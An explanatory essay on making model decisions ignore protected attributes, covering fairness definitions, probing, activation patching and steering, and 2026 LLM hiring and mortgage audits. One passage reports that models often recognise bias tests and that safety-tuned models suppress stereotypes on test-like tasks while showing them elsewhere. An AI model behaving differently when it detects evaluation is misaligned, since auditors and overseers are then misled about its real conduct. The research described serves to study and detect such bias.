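# Making a Model's Decisions Ignore Forbidden Factors in Its Internal Computation

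## What it would mean for a decision to ignore a factor

In machine learning, a forbidden factor is a feature of a person or an input that should not influence a model's decision. Race is a familiar example, since United States law bars employers from rejecting applicants because of it. Lawyers call such a feature a protected attribute. Other examples arise with language models. If a user asks a factual question and mentions the answer they expect, their expectation should not change the model's answer, because the facts don't depend on what the user believes. Signs in a prompt that someone is testing the model should not change its behaviour either, because the test would then reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

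Anyone can check a model's decisions from outside, by comparing groups or by submitting the same application twice under two different names. But a neural network computes a great many intermediate numbers between its input and its decision. The factor may sit among those numbers, ready to affect some future case, even when every decision so far looks clean. So "ignoring" a factor could mean at least four things:

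- Output parity: different groups get the same average outcomes, or the same error rates.
- Counterfactual invariance: the decision on each individual case stays the same when the factor changes. The usual test is a matched pair, two inputs that are the same except for the factor or a signal of it, such as a name.
- Non-use: the network's internal numbers reveal the factor, but the decision does not depend on it.
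- Non-encoding: the internal numbers do not reveal the factor at all.

The central question is which of these four requirements an engineer can enforce inside a network, and with how much assurance. This is difficult partly because the requirements can conflict, as a small invented example shows.

### A hiring score

A firm scores job applicants. Let A be the forbidden factor, equal to 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Each applicant has some experience Q and lives in a neighbourhood with an index N, and the firm computes a score S:

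Q = 5 − A + U_Q

N = 2A + U_N

S = 2Q − 0.5N − A

U_Q and U_N stand for everything else that shapes a person's experience and address, and both average zero in each group. An average applicant with A = 0 therefore has Q = 5 and N = 0, and scores 10. An average applicant with A = 1 has Q = 4 and N = 2, and scores 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. Two points of the four-point gap come through experience, one through neighbourhood, and one from the firm subtracting A directly.

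Suppose the firm wants equal averages and changes only the last coefficient, from −1 to +3. The second group's mean becomes 8 − 1 + 3 = 10, so average parity holds. But the model still uses A directly, with a coefficient three times as large in magnitude as before.

| Coefficient on A | Mean score, A = 0 | Mean score, A = 1 | Change in score when only A goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 6 | −1 |
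| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| +3 | 10 | 10 | +3 |

The middle row deletes A from the formula, which is what most people would try first. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) lists this as "fairness through unawareness". It treats matched applicants equally but leaves a three-point gap in the averages, because experience and neighbourhood are proxies, meaning permitted inputs that carry information about A. No single coefficient on A satisfies both tests, because equal averages require +3 and equal treatment of matched applicants requires 0.

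### Equal outcomes between groups

Output parity has two standard forms. Write Ŷ for the decision (1 if the firm offers an interview) and Y for the outcome that the firm is trying to predict (1 if the person would do the job well). Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

American regulators apply a looser test of the same kind, the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats this rule as a weaker form of demographic parity.

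Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older complaints about demographic parity. A firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match, and this can happen without any ill will when the firm has little data on one group. And if the true outcome Y is more common in one group, even a perfect predictor violates parity. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who share the same true outcome:

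P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this condition requires good candidates to get interviews at the same rate in every group, and with y = 0 it requires the same for poor candidates. A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition.

Substituting the first two hiring equations into the adjusted score gives S = 10 + 2U_Q − 0.5U_N, which does not contain A. If the background terms have the same distribution in both groups, the score does too, and the firm satisfies demographic parity at any cut-off. An auditor who sees only decisions, groups and outcomes cannot detect the +3.

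The law has a separate doctrine for what that auditor misses. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes two doctrines in American and European law. Disparate impact concerns outcomes across groups and allows for practices that the business needs. Disparate treatment concerns the use of the attribute itself, and one way to prove it is to argue that a similarly situated person outside the group would have fared better. That argument is about something that did not happen, so it needs a different kind of mathematics.

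### The same person in the other group

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background variables. The hiring example is one, provided that its equations describe how experience, addresses and scores come about and don't just summarize a dataset. Plečko and Bareinboim's formal version has four parts: the background variables, the observed variables, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

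An intervention, written do(A = 0), replaces the equation that determines A with the constant 0 and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This differs from ordinary conditioning because P(Y | A = 0) describes the people who have A = 0, while P(Y | do(A = 0)) describes the whole population if everyone had that value (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2022, *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*). The two are equal in the hiring example, but they differ when a third variable influences both A and the outcome.

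A counterfactual is narrower still, because it concerns one individual whose facts are already known. Kusner and colleagues compute it in three steps. Suppose an applicant has A = 1, Q = 5 and N = 3, so the original score is 10 − 1.5 − 1 = 7.5. The first step, abduction, infers the background terms from these values, giving U_Q = 1 and U_N = 1. The second, action, sets A to 0. The third, prediction, reruns the equations with the same background terms, which changes experience to 6, the neighbourhood index to 1 and the score to 11.5. Under this model, the applicant would have scored four points more if they had belonged to the other group.

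Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if such a change never alters the distribution of its predictions:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X holds the person's other recorded features, U holds the background terms, and the subscript says which value the intervention gives to A.

A matched pair on paper is a cruder test. It changes A to 0 in a copy of the application but leaves experience at 5 and neighbourhood at 3. The score moves from 7.5 to 8.5, a difference of one point, where the full counterfactual gave four. With the +3 coefficient, the matched pair shows a three-point difference (11.5 against 8.5), while the full counterfactual shows none, since this applicant scores 11.5 in either group.

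A model can use the forbidden factor openly and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and also have more accidents. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges that race. Adding race to a linear regression corrects for the difference in colour preference, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness.

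The right verdict on the hiring firm depends on which causal routes from A to the decision ought to count, the subject of path-specific effects. People who build tests have to choose which routes to count. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, made both kinds of pair for a medical dataset and a criminal-justice dataset. In one set they flipped only the race field. In the other they also had a language model rewrite any features it identified as affected by race. A user's suggested answer poses much less of a problem, because deleting it leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

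### Looking inside the network

Activations are the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers for a given input. Most language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of activations for each token.

That list is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

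h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, and h′_ℓ is the stream after attention's output is added. The MLP transforms each position separately. Because the layers add to the stream, anything an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. The decision could therefore pick up a forbidden factor in many places.

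A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a factor from activations. It is often a single direction w in activation space. The probe takes the inner product of w and the activation vector h, and predicts "group 1" if the result is large. Barez and colleagues consider a successful probe good evidence that the information is present, but they warn that it doesn't show that the model uses the information. They also warn that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent.

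Activation patching tests whether a network uses A. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, such as two applications that differ only in A, and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the first input again, replacing one component's activations with those from the second input. If the score changes, that component passes some of the difference between the inputs on to the output. Anderson and colleagues describe the swap as a do() intervention on the network's own computation. Work on internals has an advantage here over causal work on society, where nobody knows the true equations for how race affects a career. A network's equations are its weights, and anyone who has them can intervene at will and run the same case again.

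Steering shifts a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector v to its activations during a run. A common way to get v is to subtract the mean activations in one set of cases from those in a contrasting set. Steering then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers have made models refuse more or less often by using the difference in activations between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that such vectors work well for several behaviours but can fail on a new task or model.

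### Present but unused, or absent

In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) define a classifier f with input O as using a quantity M if P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some pair of values, and as not using M otherwise. They prove that a factor can be readable from a model's internal representation and still be unused. Suppose the representation is the pair (M, Z), with Z independent of M, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly, but changing M does not change the output. Similarly, a hiring network that stored A in one activation and Q in another, and then returned 2Q, would not use its stored copy of A, although Q itself would still contain some information about A.

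Real networks show something similar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They removed from its final activations every direction that linear probes could use to read a given property, then measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Fine-grained parts of speech were about as easy to read, at 90%, but removing them cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since removing as many random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. Even so, they found almost no relationship between how well a probe could read a property and how much word prediction depended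 on it.

The phrase result is weaker evidence of non-use than it first appears. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries, leaving only a remnant in the final layer. Barez and colleagues add that a network may keep redundant copies of a property, so removing one may not change its behaviour. A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that in vision transformers that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flips the answer, even though probes recover little of the count from them.

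Non-encoding seems to avoid all this, because a decision cannot depend on information that its input lacks. Formally, it requires the representation Z to be statistically independent of A. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this independence guarantees demographic parity if the decision depends on Z alone. If Z is instead independent of A among people with the same true outcome, the decision satisfies equalized odds. Full independence limits accuracy when the groups differ in the share of people who would do the job well. If those shares are π₀ and π₁, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. With shares of 60% and 40%, they must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

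Their experiments show the same tradeoff. On one tabular benchmark, which they had altered to widen the difference between groups, the strongest method lowered the best probe's score for detecting group membership from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The gap in selection rates fell from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the model's score on its own task, measured on the same scale as the probe's, fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

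Non-encoding also depends on which layer one examines. In the hiring firm's adjusted formula, A has a weight of +3, which exactly cancels the traces of A in experience and neighbourhood. If a network computed this score and its last layer held only the result, no probe could read A from that layer. But two applicants with the same experience and neighbourhood who differed in A would still score three points apart.

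## Why equal outputs do not settle the matter

Economists have tested employers for decades by sending them pairs of job applications that differ only in the factor being tested, then counting the replies to each. This experiment is inexpensive to run on language models, and in 2026 several teams ran it on a large scale. They found small average gaps or none for most current models. Individual decisions look less consistent than these averages, though, and no audit of this kind can show what a network computes before it answers.

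### What the 2026 hiring audits found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put fourteen models in the role of a hiring manager. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model evaluated all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone screen for each profile.

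The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American firms had measured a gap of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, two did so more weakly, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women. However, the evidence for a change of direction after 2023 rests on a single early model, which approved 91% of candidates.

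Post-training, in which developers adapt a model that has only learned to predict text to instructions and human preferences, probably explains much of the change. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training, using profiles that explicitly stated each candidate's demographics. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the models barely responded to demographics or qualifications before post-training. The weight they gave to qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%, so much of the change comes from tuned models responding more strongly to everything in the application. Across all the tuned models, female candidates were selected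 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) found even less. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five newer models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. To test how small a disparity their rankings could detect, they planted artificial disparities in the data. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero, so small effects remain possible.

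The design of Vohra and Ravikiran's test mattered about as much as the names did. In the rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the margin of error is too wide to say which is bigger. A side test of reworded instructions also seemed to show a penalty for Black names, but they noticed that their schedule had paired those names with weaker applications. The penalty disappeared when they compared the same applications.

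The models could also often tell that they were being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave all four copies the same rank every time, but they did this even when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have tied the applications simply because they were otherwise identical. When the four applications varied in quality, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time. Recognising the test matters because *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety-tuned models can suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests and still show them on tasks that don't.

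A November study seems to contradict the earlier results on gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions each, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the candidate's career or qualifications. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women by 1.85 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

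The contradiction comes mostly from what changed between versions. Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions along with the names, using words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up on 300 résumés and four models, they separated the two. With the wording fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.19% to 1.47% in three models. GPT-4o-mini's estimate fell by 0.41%, which is within the margin of error. The wording used for men raised estimates in every model and both roles. So whether GPT-4o-mini discriminates in this study depends on whether "empathetic" is a fact about the candidate or part of how people describe women.

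Adding context to a prompt can also change an audit's result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Karvonen and Marks added realistic detail to hiring prompts and found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. An audit result therefore holds for a particular prompt, output format and set of names, and a company that changes any of them needs a new audit.

### Equal averages with unequal pairs

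Suppose an audit has N pairs. Let b be the number in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Then

average gap = (b − c) / N

share of split pairs = (b + c) / N

Suppose an audit tests a model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the forbidden factor, and let b and c be the numbers of pairs in which the decision changes in each direction. Output parity requires only that b equal c, while counterfactual invariance requires both to be zero. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for these audits, compares b with c, so a model can pass it even when the decision changes in thousands of pairs, as long as the changes in the two directions balance.

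The figures that Gao and colleagues report show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Average gap, White minus Black (points) | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Share of pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

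GPT-oss-120b has no significant gap, yet it made different decisions about the two candidates in twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo. It also accepted only about 13% of candidates, so roughly 45% of its acceptances went to a candidate whose counterpart it rejected. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap, but it made the same decision about both candidates far more often than the other models in the table.

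Not all split pairs reflect racial discrimination. Two different White names might also get different decisions, but Gao and colleagues had no such pairs for comparison. Some splits may also be random, since Vohra and Ravikiran warn that the setting Gao and colleagues used does not make a model's answers fully repeatable. Still, in 2,803 pairs, GPT-oss-120b's decisions differed because of the name or chance, not qualifications.

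Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found something similar with Indian surnames. Across four models, they found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and other surnames. But when they removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one surgeon's résumé at 30 under a protected-group surname and 70 under another. In both cases the two names had tied on the original résumé. Roy and colleagues picked these examples afterwards and also found large differences in the other direction, so the examples show how wide individual gaps can get but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

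### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England combined a matched-pair audit with an examination of the network's internals. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Each application also gave a credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model with public weights. They let it answer only A for approve or B for deny, and measured its confidence by the gap between its internal scores (logits) for the two letters.

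Gemma approved 409 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 with Black-associated names (27.13%), and its confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. This result still falls slightly short of counterfactual invariance, because the two applicants got different decisions in 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the White name in 12 of these and only the Black name in 10. The 22 pairs are just 1.5% of the total, but Gemma rejected both applicants in most pairs. Among the 419 pairs in which it approved at least one applicant, 5.3% got different decisions.

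They then compared activations at the last token, where the decision forms. For each layer ℓ they subtracted the White-named application's activations from its Black-named twin's and averaged over all pairs:

μ^ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ (h^ℓ_{i,B} − h^ℓ_{i,W})

The length of this difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a demographic signal and suppresses it just before answering.

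The paper's figures weaken the case for the word "amplifies". The difference grew between layers 24 and 46, but the whole residual stream grew too, so the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layers.

The signal is systematic, however. As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the calculation with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the average difference was much shorter. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of the peculiarities of individual names, so a direction that remains must reflect something that separates the two groups. This is good evidence that Gemma encodes a group difference, though it need not be race alone, since names also carry some information about class and education.

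They could not trace the information about race to a single feature. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. At four layers they looked for the features that differed most between Black-named and White-named applications, but none had an obvious racial meaning. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) describes features that correlate with Black patients in the older Gemma-2 models on medical text. It also reports that strengthening these features made a model more likely to predict that a patient would become "belligerent". A failed search with one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that no such feature exists.

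### What steering at forty times the natural size shows

Tripathy and Buckmann next tested whether the difference vector could change decisions by steering Gemma with it in both directions, one layer at a time. They used strengths from α = 5 to α = 40, where α = 1 shifts an application by the average difference between the two groups. In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma had approved 32 applications with White names. Steering those towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials at α = 40, but doing so in the earliest or latest layers had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden information is "decision-relevant".

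That conclusion is sound if it means that this direction can change decisions, but it doesn't show that the direction affects decisions on ordinary applications. If the natural difference is 1% of the activation, then forty times that is about 40%, far more than changing an applicant's name produces. The matched-pair audit tests the difference at its natural size, and there the split was 12 to 10 and average confidence did not change.

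Two different mechanisms would produce both results. In one, the effect is real but tiny. For example, if a push of 40 units just cancels an approved application's lead of 4 logits, and the effect is proportional, then a push of one unit reduces the lead by 0.1 logits. That would flip only borderline applications, and an audit of 1,500 pairs could easily miss it.

In the other, ordinary applications never trigger the effect at all. Let r be the model's reading along the race direction, and suppose r always lies between −1 and 1 for real applications. Now take the rule

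approval score = credit − max(0, r − 10)

Race does not influence any real decision here, because r never reaches 10. But steering r to 40 subtracts 30 points, and every application is rejected.

There is evidence for the second mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions, including ones based on average differences, often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. Sometimes this is harmless because the change doesn't affect what later layers compute. But it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, so that the experimenter sees the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

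In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily this can mislead by planting silent pathways in four language models and running 1.4 million interventions on them. Many interventions succeeded only through the planted pathways. Checking how far the altered activations lay from their nearest natural neighbours did not reliably expose these cases, and on one task it did worse than guessing. The problem seems rare in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the check for out-of-range neurons can miss cases in which each neuron looks normal and only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen also tested pushes of only up to five times the average difference, so their results don't show what happens at forty times.

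Tripathy and Buckmann also found that moving White-named approvals towards the Black average produced many denials, while moving Black-named approvals towards the White average produced few. They read this asymmetry as a directional bias. However, a direction that lowers the approval score one way and raises it the other would give the same result. The proper counterpart to the first test is to move Black-named denials towards the White average and count the new approvals. That push was also much less effective, which points to some asymmetry, but the denied applications may have started further from the borderline.

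Steering did almost nothing in the late layers, even though the difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late signal still carried information, Tripathy and Buckmann took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at α = 10, outperforming layer 24's own vector. They conclude that the later signal is amplified information rather than accumulated noise.

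The experiment did not scale the vectors to the same length. The late vectors are far longer, so the same α gives a far bigger push, which would be expected to flip more decisions even if the signal had not improved. The experiment does suggest that the late vector still points in a direction that matters at layer 24. Showing that it works better would require shrinking it to the length of layer 24's vector and repeating the test. The steering placebo has the same flaw. Vectors from same-race pairs flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter. A fairer control would stretch them or use random vectors of equal length.

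Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also gave equal decisions on the 1,500 pairs, and their difference vectors also grew from layer to layer, but steering affected them differently. In Qwen, steering worked best on Black-named applications and in later layers. If steering uncovered a prejudice that all these models had absorbed from similar text, one would expect that prejudice to point the same way in each. In Llama, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had any effect, the combined probability of answering A or B fell below one half, so the model was no longer properly answering the question.

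Reworded instructions and light fine-tuning also brought racial gaps back into Gemma's decisions. This is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the prompt or weights change, but it doesn't show that the model used race beforehand.

### What it takes to show use

A probe and a network's later layers both read the same activations, but they learn separately. Training gives the probe whatever weights best predict the factor. Nothing forces the next layer to use those weights. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the factor lies along a direction v with Wv = 0, then

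W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The probe can read v perfectly while the layer's result stays the same.

A successful probe is not enough to show even that a model encodes a factor, because a flexible probe can memorise which words belong to which class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the probe on randomly labelled words. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of encoding. When the words are names, it also makes sense to test the probe on names left out of its training data.

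To show that a model uses a factor, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its decision changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively and studied a probe for truth in its activations. They broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The model kept giving valid true-or-false answers, so the changes did not come from breaking it. The comparison with random features and the validity check make the result convincing, and most steering studies would benefit from both.

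A removal test can also make a factor look unused when it isn't. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to match opening and closing brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply each bracket was nested, yet removing that information from the residual stream barely affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further experiments indicated that the directions carrying nesting information help determine where attention goes, so the small effect of removal does not prove that the network ignores depth.

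For race, the closest thing to direct evidence of use comes from swapping activations between real applications, which keeps them at their natural size instead of amplifying them. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes a search for the part of a Gemma model's activations that represents race in admissions and hiring decisions. Swapping that part between applications changed the decision as predicted in up to 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases. This evidence is still limited because the search optimises for changed decisions, and Liu and Chen found that searches of this type tend to exploit hidden pathways wherever these exist.

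Shrinking a factor in a model's internal representation doesn't guarantee a matching change in its outputs either. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that compressing the internal gender direction in language models that recommend products or content made their activations less sensitive to gender, but the differences in their recommendations did not shrink to match. Gender was probably also reaching the output by other routes.

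A fairly simple experiment on the mortgage model would be more decisive. In 22 pairs of applications, something about the name changed Gemma's decision. A researcher could swap only the component along the difference vector within each of these pairs, at its natural size and at layers 18 to 24, and see whether the decisions switch. Swapping random components of equal size would be the control. If the decisions switched with the difference vector but not with the random components, that would be evidence that the model uses the group difference on ordinary applications. If they didn't, the different decisions would more likely come from quirks of particular names, or from a route that the vector does not capture.

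## Which routes from the factor to the decision are forbidden

Proof that a model uses race is not enough to show that it treats anyone unfairly. In the hiring example, belonging to the second group lowers an applicant's score partly by lowering their experience. Many people think a firm may consider experience, but few would accept it subtracting a point for group membership itself. So before engineers can make a model ignore a factor, someone has to decide which causal routes from the factor to the decision are acceptable.

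### The three routes in the hiring score

The four-point gap in average hiring scores splits into −1 along the direct route, −1 through neighbourhood and −2 through experience. Because the equations are linear, each figure is the product of the coefficients along its route. For neighbourhood, this is 2 × (−0.5) = −1.

Experience and neighbourhood are mediators, variables through which A affects the score. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) uses mediators to separate direct from indirect effects without assuming linear equations. Let M(0) be the values the mediators would take if A were 0. Then S(1, M(0)) is the score an applicant would get if the firm treated them as having A = 1, but their experience and neighbourhood were what they would have been with A = 0.

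natural direct effect = E[S(1, M(0))] − E[S(0)]

natural indirect effect = E[S(1)] − E[S(1, M(0))]

In the hiring example, the direct effect is 9 − 10 = −1 and the indirect effect is 6 − 9 = −3. A path-specific effect extends the idea to any chosen set of routes by setting A to 1 along those routes and to 0 along all others. For the direct and neighbourhood routes together, it is 8 − 10 = −2.

| Requirement | Routes it rules out | Effect along them now | Average gap that remains without them |
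|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Direct | −1 | −3 |
| No effect except through experience | Direct, neighbourhood | −2 | −2 |
| Counterfactual fairness | All three | −4 | 0 |

A matched pair that differs only in the A field tests the first row and nothing else.

Nabi and Shpitser invent a case where a third variable makes group averages misleading. A firm hires 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without, so it seems to treat the groups about equally. But 99% of the men have a conviction, compared with 1% of the women, and the firm's preference for men hides a heavy penalty for convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, the firm would hire 3.5% of the people with one and 12.5% of those without.

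### Ruling out every route: the law school data

Counterfactual fairness, as defined by Kusner and colleagues, rules out the total effect for each individual. They reject a weaker version that requires only a zero average effect, because a predictor could satisfy it by harming half the population and favouring the other half. The simplest way to meet their definition is to base predictions only on things that A does not affect. They describe three ways of finding such things, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last.

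Level 1 uses only recorded features that A does not influence. This requires little causal knowledge, but few features qualify when A is race or sex. Level 2 assumes that hidden traits help cause the recorded features, and estimates each person's traits from their record. Level 3 assumes that each feature is the sum of a part that A explains and an individual remainder, and uses the remainder. In the hiring example, U_Q and U_N are such remainders.

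Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected all of these, so Level 1 allowed no inputs. For Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", which is independent of race and sex and affects LSAT scores and both sets of grades. For Level 3 they predicted earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and used the errors of those predictions as inputs.

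| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Individual remainders | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. This difference overstates the accuracy lost by making the predictors fair, because Kusner and colleagues think that race and sex also distort the first-year grades, and a fair predictor should not reproduce that distortion.

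The evidence on fairness is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. "Counterfactual Fairness" tests the full and unaware predictors by assuming that its Level 2 model is true, using it to simulate students with a different race or sex, and comparing the predictions. The predictions shifted with race but hardly at all with sex, because the model contained only weak links between sex and the scores. This shows that the method works if its causal model is right, but it can't test whether the model is right.

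### Training under a constraint on some routes

A firm that accepts the experience route needs something more selective. Nabi and Shpitser propose to train a model while limiting the effect along the unfair routes:

1. Draw the causal graph and mark the unfair routes.
2. Find a formula g that estimates the effect along those routes from data D. This is possible only if the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it.
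3. Choose the model's parameters α to make the data as probable as possible, while keeping the estimated effect between two limits: maximise L(D; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_u.
4. Use the resulting "fair world" model to make predictions about new people.

The last step is difficult because new applicants come from the unfair world, so their mediators still carry the unfair influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's own value for any variable whose equation the constraint may have changed, and instead average over the values that variable could take in the fair world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019), a follow-up, identifies this step as a key difficulty.

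They tested the method on COMPAS, a risk tool used in American pretrial decisions, with records from Broward County, Florida. They predicted whether Black and White defendants would reoffend, treating the route from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct route as unfair. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from White to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they limited this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race from the inputs instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

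They also estimated the direct effect of race on the COMPAS scores and got an odds ratio of 2.1, which they call severe discrimination. But COMPAS does not take race as an input, so it cannot use race directly. The 2.1 probably reflects effects that pass through information missing from their graph, such as the family history and social status that the tool considers. An effect is "direct" only relative to the mediators that the analyst has recorded. Recording more of them might show that some of this effect runs through other routes, which people may or may not consider fair.

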